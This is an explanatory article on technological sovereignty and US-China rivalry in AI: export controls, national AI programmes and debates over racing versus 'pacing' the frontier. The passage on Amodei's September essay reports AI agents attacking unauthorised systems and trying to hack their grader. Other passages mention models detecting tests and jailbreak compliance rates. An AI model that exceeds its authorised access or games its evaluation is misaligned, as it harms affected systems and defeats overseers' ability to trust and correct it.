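# Technological sovereignty and great-power competition as drivers of AI development and misuse

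## What technological sovereignty and great-power competition mean for AI

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain, run and govern a critical technology without another state being able to cut off its access. Great-power competition is the contest for advantage among the strongest states. In artificial intelligence (AI), those are chiefly the United States and China. Governments that want independence, an advantage over other states, or both spend money on AI, change the rules for the companies that build it, and decide which foreigners may buy the parts needed to build it. These choices affect how fast AI develops, how much care its builders take, and who can use it to cause harm.

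Governments build little AI themselves. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private US investment in 2024. A state that wants to compete therefore works mostly through companies it does not own, using contracts, permits, subsidies and trade rules. Segal points out that these companies also have leverage, because they could cut a weaker state off from data, models or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

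### Sovereignty, self-sufficiency and leadership

Most people who have tried to define technological sovereignty mean something narrower than making everything at home, which is how the term is often understood. *Technology sovereignty* (Edler, Blind and colleagues, 2020), from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, requires only that a state can develop the technologies it deems critical, or buy them abroad "without one-sided structural dependency". It explicitly rejects autarky, or full self-sufficiency. *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, not Autarky* (March and Schieferdecker, 2021), by two other German scholars, likewise ties the concept to competence and continued trade.

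Edler and colleagues also offer a procedure for deciding whether a state has a sovereignty problem. The analyst first asks whether the technology is indispensable and whether an outside shock could threaten access to it. The second step is to identify what the technology is indispensable for (defence, hospitals, exports), because a substitute may exist for one purpose and not for another. The analyst then picks the right unit to assess, which for Germany is normally the European Union, and compares what that unit can do itself with what it can reliably get from others. There is a problem only if both are inadequate. *Strategically securing technological sovereignty* (2025), by Germany's Council for Technological Sovereignty, allows for domestic production where a state would otherwise lose its ability to act or fall into one-sided dependence.

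France is one example of a country pursuing sovereignty. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, the French company Mistral trains its own models and is building large data centres in Europe, but with chips from the American company Nvidia. China comes closest to pursuing self-sufficiency. Its developers increasingly run Chinese models on Chinese chips in Chinese clouds, though its chip factories still use imported machines. The declared aim of the United States is leadership, which means having more capable AI than rival states or more of it in use. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump tied US leadership in AI to security and to "dominance across many domains".

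Leadership is relative, so two rivals cannot both have it, whereas in principle every state could have sovereignty at once. A state can also lead without being self-sufficient. The United States, for example, has the most compute in the world but depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer for nearly all the chips that supply it.

People use "AI sovereignty" to mean different things. In Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026), four researchers distinguish a "harder" sovereignty, where every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, where a government keeps some control over its dependencies. They judge the harder version unaffordable for most countries and warn that the softer one can mislead because the foreign vendor still has more power. Vendors have also helped popularize the term. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws on earlier research that found Nvidia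 was among the first and main promoters of the phrase "sovereign AI". Nvidia sells the chips that governments buy to pursue sovereignty, which is a reason to examine how much control those purchases give them.

### The layers of AI

An AI service depends on layers of inputs, which engineers call a stack. A state may control one layer but have no influence over the next.

The machines that make chips are at the bottom of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. American and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment.

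The design and manufacture of AI chips are separate businesses. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

The third layer is data centres and the power to run them. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and holds most of the world's AI compute. China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States.

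American companies also lead in trained models, though less clearly. The United Nations University (UNU) reports a count of 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, but such counts do not measure how capable the models are. Chinese developers dominate among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. CSET ranks their models in nine of the top ten places for quality.

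Applications, such as assistants, coding tools, and hospital and government software, are the top layer. American companies have the most users outside China and Chinese companies serve the Chinese market, but no state dominates this layer as the Netherlands does lithography. Small countries can build their own systems at this level. Singapore, which makes no cutting-edge AI chips and uses both American and Chinese clouds, has developed open language models for Southeast Asian languages and keeps control of its data and applications.

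A dependency matters more when the supplier can exploit it quickly. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can end a foreign customer's access the same day. A ban on chip sales works slowly, because chips already delivered keep running and only growth stops. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded. Hosting a system domestically does not by itself end dependence on a foreign supplier. CSET describes how Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, markets "sovereign" packages of models and hardware to foreign governments, which host the system on their own soil but still rely on Chinese technology to keep it up to date. CSET calls the usual result "partial sovereignty" and reports that every country it examined other than the United States and China has settled for some form of it.

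### From China's 2017 plan to the orders of 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A year later Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, predicted in his essay "AI Nationalism" that as machine learning became more important economically and militarily, governments would favour their own AI industries, block foreign takeovers and restrict the movement of talent, and that an arms race would follow. He wondered whether Britain would have done better if DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had stayed independent.

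On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department introduced export controls requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning model then on sale. Three days later, Trump rescinded earlier federal directives on AI and made American dominance in AI the stated policy.

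The events listed in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) show that the rest of 2025 followed that pattern. The White House published an AI Action Plan on 23 July, and on 26 July China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a 13-point plan for governing AI worldwide. In December the State Department brought several countries together to sign Pax Silica, a declaration on securing supply chains for chips and data centres. The next day Trump issued an order to curb US states' AI laws.

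Security became more central to US AI policy in 2026. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarises an order of 2 June on AI "innovation and security". The order (Federal Register, 2026) commits the government to working with industry to harden public and private computer systems, and to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It also still refers to "global AI dominance". Meanwhile, middle powers, which have wealth and influence but cannot match the two leaders in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), were investing in independence. Britain, for example, had set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million in funding.

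On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that SI has the same meaning as AI in existing federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Statutes and older documents keep the term "artificial intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, but a federal paper on SI may concern an ordinary program, such as one that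 sorts benefit claims.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI can do harm in ways that call for different remedies. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, whether by a lone criminal, a terrorist group or a government. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a medical system gives a wrong dose. Loss of control means AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot correct.

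The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest scientific survey of the field, similarly divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as the loss of jobs. Malicious use covers fraud and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability.

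The distinction matters for policy because protection against one danger may do nothing about another. The usual safeguards (training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, watching accounts for abuse) are meant to stop customers from misusing the model. They do not stop a government that owns the model and can have them removed. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly would end the worry about loss of control, but it would also be an excellent tool for an owner who meant harm.

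### Four routes from rivalry to misuse

Rivalry between states could raise the risk of misuse by leaving developers less time for safeguards. Before a release, a careful developer tests whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, adds protections where it can, and tests again, which delays the product. If being first brings a large reward, the developer has a reason to shorten this work, and a government that wants its national champion in front has a reason not to object. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Testing has therefore changed what companies release, but it is getting harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most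 such commitments remain voluntary, and a company under pressure can drop a voluntary commitment more easily than it can break a law. Researchers can use formal models of races to work out when a competitor would cut safety, and experiments and company records to see whether people do. The history of export controls bears on the reverse claim, that a longer lead gives developers or governments extra time and that they use it for safety.

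Competition for technological sovereignty can also increase the risk of misuse by adding developers and encouraging them to release their models openly. Each national programme adds a team that can make mistakes and a set of model parameters that someone can steal. Programmes that start from behind have good reasons to publish openly, since outside developers then improve the model for free; the Stanford researchers name Chile and Taiwan among the governments paying for open models of their own. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. State-backed computing has spread, though unevenly. Stanford's AI Index counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, but only 2 in South Asia. However, a national model that is much less capable than those already free to download gives criminals nothing new.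 Researchers need to test whether national programmes add to the means of misuse already available.

States also buy AI, and a government that fears a rival may want it for mass surveillance, for breaking into foreign networks or for weapons that choose their own targets. It may also press companies that decline to help. Segal describes the dispute of late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Segal reads as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate others. In China, according to Segal, the Communist Party steers private technology firms toward state goals under a policy of military-civil fusion. A government may spy on its own citizens without a foreign rival to prompt it, so attributing a state's misuse of AI to competition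 requires evidence of what competition added.

Rivalry may also weaken cooperation against dangers that both sides share. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen, and each could benefit from the other's warnings. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries had endorsed in Paris. In September 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Some joint work continues. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies advised on the survey by Bengio and colleagues. China is on the list of nominating countries, but the United States is not. How much the loss of cooperation matters depends on whether rival states can agree on limits and check that the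 other side keeps them.

Competition can also reduce misuse. A state that fears theft by a rival has reason to guard its best models closely, and security that stops spies also makes theft harder for criminals. The intellectual property protections in the June 2026 order are an example of such security. The risks also depend on what each rival wants. If Washington wants the most capable model and Beijing wants the widest use of good ones, then rushed development at the frontier is less of a concern than it looks, and wide release is more of a concern.

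### Three views of the race

Three views dominate the debate over what governments should do. The first is that staying ahead of rivals is the safest course, because a country with a clear lead has room to be cautious and can keep the most dangerous capabilities from hostile actors. The second, which many middle powers prefer, is that each country needs AI under its own control, because a state that another can cut off at will cannot protect its citizens or enforce its own rules. More moderate supporters of this view would accept what Tabassi (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, calls "managed interdependence", which relies on alliances and partnerships to reduce the risks of depending on others. The third view is that the race itself is the danger, because it rewards whoever takes the least care, and that rivals should slow down together.

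## The case for staying ahead of rivals

American leaders in government and business largely agree that the United States should lead in AI, but they disagree about how to stay ahead. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that at a Washington summit in September 2025 they were deeply split over whether to sell advanced chips to China and how far to regulate AI. One camp wants American developers to go as fast as they can. Another wants to sell American chips almost everywhere, including China. A third wants to keep the best chips from China, widen the American lead, and use part of that lead to slow down and make AI safer.

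All three camps fear what a rival would do if it led in AI. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

### Full speed

The Trump administration made the case for speed in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem, meaning its developers, chips, models and customers, will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". It recommends faster permits for data centres, fewer federal rules, and less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI laws. It also proposes that American companies sell allies complete packages of chips, models and applications.

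David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's chief adviser on AI in 2025, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American start-ups and help China. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit an established company and burden its smaller competitors. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the Pax Silica agreement on supply chains, believes America can stay ahead, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (2026).

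The argument runs as follows:

1. The country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the most wealth and military power.
2. China is close behind and will not slow down because the United States does.
3. Regulation at home is the main threat to the American lead that Washington can remove. (Disputed)
4. Washington should therefore clear obstacles out of its developers' way and add no new ones.

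Events in September 2026 gave the second premise some support. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, suspect that this reflects the state of relations with Washington more than a permanent view. They think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

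Speed also matters more if AI can do the research that produces better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Each advance would then speed up the next, so a few months lost early could become a much larger gap later. A rule that binds only American companies would delay them but not their foreign rivals.

The disputed premise is about regulation. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up, so he did not put American regulation first (Chhabra, 2025). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, complains about regulation at home, but he complains mainly about the export controls that keep his company out of China. The effect of regulation also depends on the rule. Fifty different state laws might well hurt a small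 start-up, but a federal duty to test only the models that take the most compute to train would not affect most start-ups.

The administration makes exceptions to its own argument. The Action Plan calls for federal experts to test leading models for national security risks and for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers. In the summer of 2026, Washington briefly restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Helberg defended the restrictions in The Star as a way to keep infrastructure safe. So officials who object to slowing down as a general precaution will still hold back a model when the danger looks concrete enough.

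Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, recounts that Trump first rejected the companies' proposal on the grounds that it would give China a competitive advantage, then on 14 September called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with the president.

The people making this case have business ties to the industry. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology companies, and Helberg used to advise the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. AI developers themselves save money and time when the US government imposes fewer rules.

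### Sell widely

Huang wants Chinese developers, who make up a large share of the world's total, to stay on the American platform. He argues that as more developers use a platform, more software is written for it, which attracts other developers. Switching platforms is also hard, because programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, using the tools that come with it. Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, work only with Nvidia's chips, so moving to another make means rewriting and retesting a lot of code.

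Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls push Chinese companies away from American technology. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia bought from Huawei instead, which gave Huawei money and experience to build better chips.

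Set out in steps:

1. The country whose chips and software most of the world's developers use will lead in AI.
2. Controls cannot stop China from getting compute for long, because its own chipmakers will fill the gap.
3. A China that can buy American chips will stay dependent on them, and this is worth more to the United States than the AI progress the chips make possible. (Disputed)
4. The United States should therefore sell to China, at least chips below its very best.

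The administration first rejected the disputed premise and then partly accepted it. The Action Plan treats denying advanced compute to adversaries as a matter of national security and calls for stricter enforcement of export controls. But around the end of 2025, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Trump let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Brussels Report noted that Washington still withheld the newer Blackwell chips. The compromise follows Huang's logic fairly closely, since Chinese developers get chips good enough to keep them on the platform while American developers keep the best. The 25% share also gives the US government a financial interest in the sales.

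Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which sets out two scenarios for competition with China, rejects the premise that export controls created China's drive to make its own chips. It points out that Beijing launched its main chipmaking programmes years before the controls began. If China wants independence anyway, selling it chips will not remove the motive. The paper also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that a supply of restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and who dismissed the worry that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, China could buy the chips and still become independent.

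In the paper's less hopeful scenario, China uses American chips at home, which frees Chinese-made chips for export to poorer countries. This is another problem for Huang, because by selling to China the United States would lose part of the global market that the policy was meant to protect.

Beijing can also refuse to buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told the country's big technology companies to stop ordering a chip Nvidia designed for China. A government that sees dependence as a trap may turn down even a good chip, in which case the United States gains neither sales nor influence from the policy.

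Huang's position is still stronger than these replies suggest, because the controls that hold China back now could hurt the United States later. If Huawei eventually catches up, Washington will have lost its hold over Chinese developers, and Nvidia will have lost revenue that pays for its research. Whether these losses outweigh the early gain depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive, and someone who expects them by 2028 has little reason to care who dominates the chip market in 2035.

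Nvidia clearly stands to lose from export controls, which close off much of a Chinese AI chip market that Huang has put at about $50 billion a year. Microsoft has also differed from Anthropic over stronger chip controls, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Microsoft sells computing from data centres around the world, so limits on where American chips may go can limit its business too.

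### Lead, then slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to keep the lead for a different reason. He thinks that AI could become dangerous even in well-meaning hands, that making it safe takes time, and that only a leader can take that time. The idea predates his essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" (*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*). He feared that governments in a tight race would abandon caution.

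In its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic gave its fullest account of what the lead is for. In the first scenario, Washington tightens the controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI, secure their computer networks and bargain with Beijing from a position of strength. In the second scenario, Washington does nothing more, and Chinese developers stay only a few months behind by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). China then puts its slightly weaker models to use in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does.

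The paper predicts that a close race would make companies and governments on both sides less careful. Anthropic adds that Chinese safeguards are already weaker. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's training to refuse). The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

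These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese model that anyone can download, but they are about misuse by customers and provide little evidence about loss of control.

In May Anthropic wanted a lead mainly for influence and security. By September Amodei also wanted to use up some of that lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, including at Anthropic. The second was an incident involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

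He thought the 2023 proposal to pause AI was premature because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

His argument has more parts than the other two:

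1. Advanced AI could escape human control or help people commit mass harm, and reducing these risks takes time.
2. If projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pulled ahead, they would run the same risks, and even if they avoided them they could dominate democracies militarily.
3. Access to compute largely decides who leads, so chip controls can widen the American lead.
4. Democracies should spend part of that lead on developing AI more slowly. (Disputed)
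5. The United States should therefore tighten the controls and slow down, but by no more than its lead.

The other two camps reject slowing down on purpose. Trump thinks it would help China, and Huang wants American companies to win by building and selling faster. Huang has said he disagrees with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and he also rejects the premise about chip controls.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei opposes trying to win by exporting to everyone. He objects to treating AI as a matter of trade policy because he expects it to change military power at least as much as nuclear weapons did. He proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join if they met its standards. Like the Action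 Plan, his proposal would spread American technology among friendly countries, but the two differ on China and on speed.

### The three steps of pacing

The September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

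Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Someone working inside the company could see what it had left out. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

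The second step is for AI companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. Such an agreement between competitors may break antitrust law, so governments would have to permit it or write it into law. Leicht and Singer point out that nobody has yet settled what to limit. It could be a model's capabilities, the amount of compute a company uses, or the share of its resources that goes into building new systems instead of running existing ones. They add that if even one major developer stayed out, the risk would be almost as great.

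The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, "to the extent this is possible". Each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. Amodei has little hope of a broad deal soon. In a television interview that week, he would say only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

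*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test and audit them, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would regulate the pace of the most advanced work in general. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, which he considers unworkable and undesirable. Anthropic has since delayed one of its training runs.

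### Why pacing depends on chips

Amodei wrote in September that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and delay reaching some dangerous capability by d months. If the rival carries on as before, the lead shrinks to L − d months, and if d is larger than L, the rival reaches the capability first.

In May Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a slowdown of a year or two, which is longer than the estimated lead. If the lead were six months, a twelve-month delay would put China six months ahead, but if it were 24 months, the United States would still be twelve months ahead. The slowdown he wants would therefore require the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic believes tighter controls could secure.

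Chip controls appeal to Amodei because they can slow China without its consent. Anthropic argues that their effect grows over time, because developers with more compute can run more experiments, find more efficient methods, and so get more out of each chip. AI that does research would strengthen the effect. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the three chip bills that Amodei supported in November: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei also wants Washington to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. In July, Anthropic blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese developers were closing the gap, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

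The complaint about distillation suggests that the limit may be looser than Amodei's rule implies. If Chinese developers keep up partly by copying American models, they will have less to copy when American developers slow down, and their progress will slow too. A six-month American delay would then shorten the lead by less than six months. This effect would be smaller if China had already copied enough to speed up its own research, and it would disappear if Chinese developers learned to advance without help.

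Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, describes American policy as undecided. In its *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds contrasted a transactional approach to China with firm enforcement of the controls, and thought a middle path more likely than either. That could leave Amodei's plan without the margin it needs.

Anthropic stands to gain from much of what it proposes. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stopping distillation would protect its main product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and was then winning the race it wanted to slow.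 A slowdown that binds every company could lock in their current ranking. Amodei himself presents coordinated pacing as a way to slow down without developers losing their commercial position.

Some of Anthropic's choices have cost it money. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 the company stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. That makes its views on China harder to explain by profit alone. Still, Anthropic would benefit if governments believed its estimates of the American lead and of how chip controls affect that lead.

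### What a country leads in

A White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said at the 2025 summit that the United States needed a "metric for winning". The camps use different metrics. Sacks has suggested American technology's share of the world market. Huang counts developers who build on American chips. Anthropic ranks the capability of a country's models first, ahead of how widely its own economy uses them, how far they spread abroad, and how well its society withstands the disruption. Even if they all agree on what an H200 can do, selling one to a Chinese company therefore counts as a gain for Sacks and Huang and a loss for Anthropic.

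In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a general lead in AI means little. One country may have the best model for mathematics while another has AI in more factories, and a company that leads in September may trail in October. He thinks a difference in ability matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. To judge whether it does, one has to know whether the advantage works outside a test, whether the other side has a defence, and how long the advantage will last.

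Cyberattacks come closest to passing his test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the bugs. Even a few months' lead is useful here, because attackers can't exploit a bug that defenders have already fixed.

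The military claim is harder to defend. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but current estimates put the gap between the United States and China in months. Bauschard also notes that a better model does not by itself produce drones. People still have to obtain the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will fly them. A model that sped up weapons design could shorten this work, but turning the designs into an army would still take time.

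### Whether a democracy would use its lead well

The case for an American lead in AI assumes that a democracy would do less harm with that lead than China would. Shultz objects that the United States is the country now relying on AI for military dominance, and that Anthropic enthusiastically supports its armed forces. He also finds no evidence for Amodei's suggestion that Chinese developers ignore the danger of losing control of AI, and he points to recent incidents at American companies as a sign that those companies are hardly preventing it themselves.

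Amodei partly agrees about democracies. In his June essay, he warns that a fleet of autonomous drones might carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that AI could work out the private details of every citizen's life from data the government can buy. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, restrict the purchase of such data, and let courts or a legal panel switch autonomous weapons off. He writes that neither governments nor companies can safely hold this power without checks.

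The US government would hold much of the power that an American lead brings, and it would have to impose those limits on itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons gives some reason to doubt that it would do so.

The comparison with China still favours the United States on some points. Chinese authorities have used facial recognition and mass surveillance against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, while American courts, elections and newspapers can expose an abuse and sometimes end it. But avoiding a Chinese lead justifies exposing the world to the risks of a race only if the gap between the two governments is large. That gap may be smaller than Anthropic assumes if AI turns out to be a poor tool for dictators. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a means of repression.

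### When a leader would slow down

Even a well-meaning government might never think its lead is large enough to let it slow down. It can't measure the lead exactly, because a rival may keep its best model secret, and a cautious official will assume the rival is closer than it looks. AI's ability to speed up research is a reason to slow down, but it also makes each month of lead more valuable, which gives the government a reason not to give any up.

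Amodei's September rule does not solve this, because it limits how far the United States may slow down but does not require it to slow down at all. Legislation could require a minimum slowdown. In November Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to help build the next one. A six-month lead would cover two or three such waits, or more if other work continued in the meantime. Congress would set the rule in advance, so nobody would have to decide under pressure whether the country was far enough ahead to wait. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argued in November that the American lead was already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

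Mowshowitz agrees with that but doubts the larger strategy. Anthropic wants to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, and Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. If those practices are too weak, as Mowshowitz believes, the gain in safety may not make up for the extra speed.

China could also cut short a lead that Washington sees as a safety margin. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were about to build AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent.

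American officials expect the US lead in AI to make China more willing to talk. In May 2026, Bessent said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss limits on AI, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The two governments did hold talks, though China may have had other reasons, such as fear of terrorists using the same models. Beijing reacted badly to Amodei's combination of cooperation and tighter controls. Its commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony", and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's help in slowing AI while trying to hold China back, as Stan recounts.

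In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a way to combine the two. They believe China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and propose that Washington threaten to throttle China's progress unless China accepts limits that bind both countries. The threat can work only if the United States is ready to drop it in return for a deal. Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place during the talks, and a government that values its lead above all would find them hard to give up afterwards.

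## The case for national control of AI

Most governments cannot expect to lead in AI, and many worry more about depending on whoever does. A country can run its hospitals and armed forces on its own models even if they are a year behind the best, but it can lose access overnight to better models rented from abroad. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe puts AI on a level with electricity and warns that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Union gets more than 80% of its technology, and 70% of its cloud computing, from outside the bloc.

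### What a supplier can do

A state that supplies chips or models can cut them off, and it may be able to pressure other countries into doing the same. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company whose chipmaking machines contain American parts. Washington can threaten to withhold those parts unless the Dutch government refuses to license sales to China.

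A supplier may also see its customers' data, because whoever hosts a model receives everything that users type into it. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from customers of its Fable model for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but if a foreign ministry used the model, an American company would hold its questions for a month.

Finally, a supplier can decide who may use a system and for what. It may not need to carry out a threat to cut off service, because a government that fears losing the service has a reason to give way in an unrelated dispute. Nolan writes that Europeans became more aware of this when President Trump imposed unexpected tariffs and demanded that Denmark give up Greenland.

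The case for national control runs as follows:

1. Hospitals, power grids and armed forces will come to rely on AI.
2. A state that supplies AI can cut off its customers, see their data or dictate how they use it.
3. An alliance with the supplier is not enough protection, because the supplier puts its own security and politics first.
4. A country can gain enough control to protect itself at a price it can afford. (Disputed)
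5. Each country should therefore have AI under its own control.

The second and third premises faced a real test in June 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

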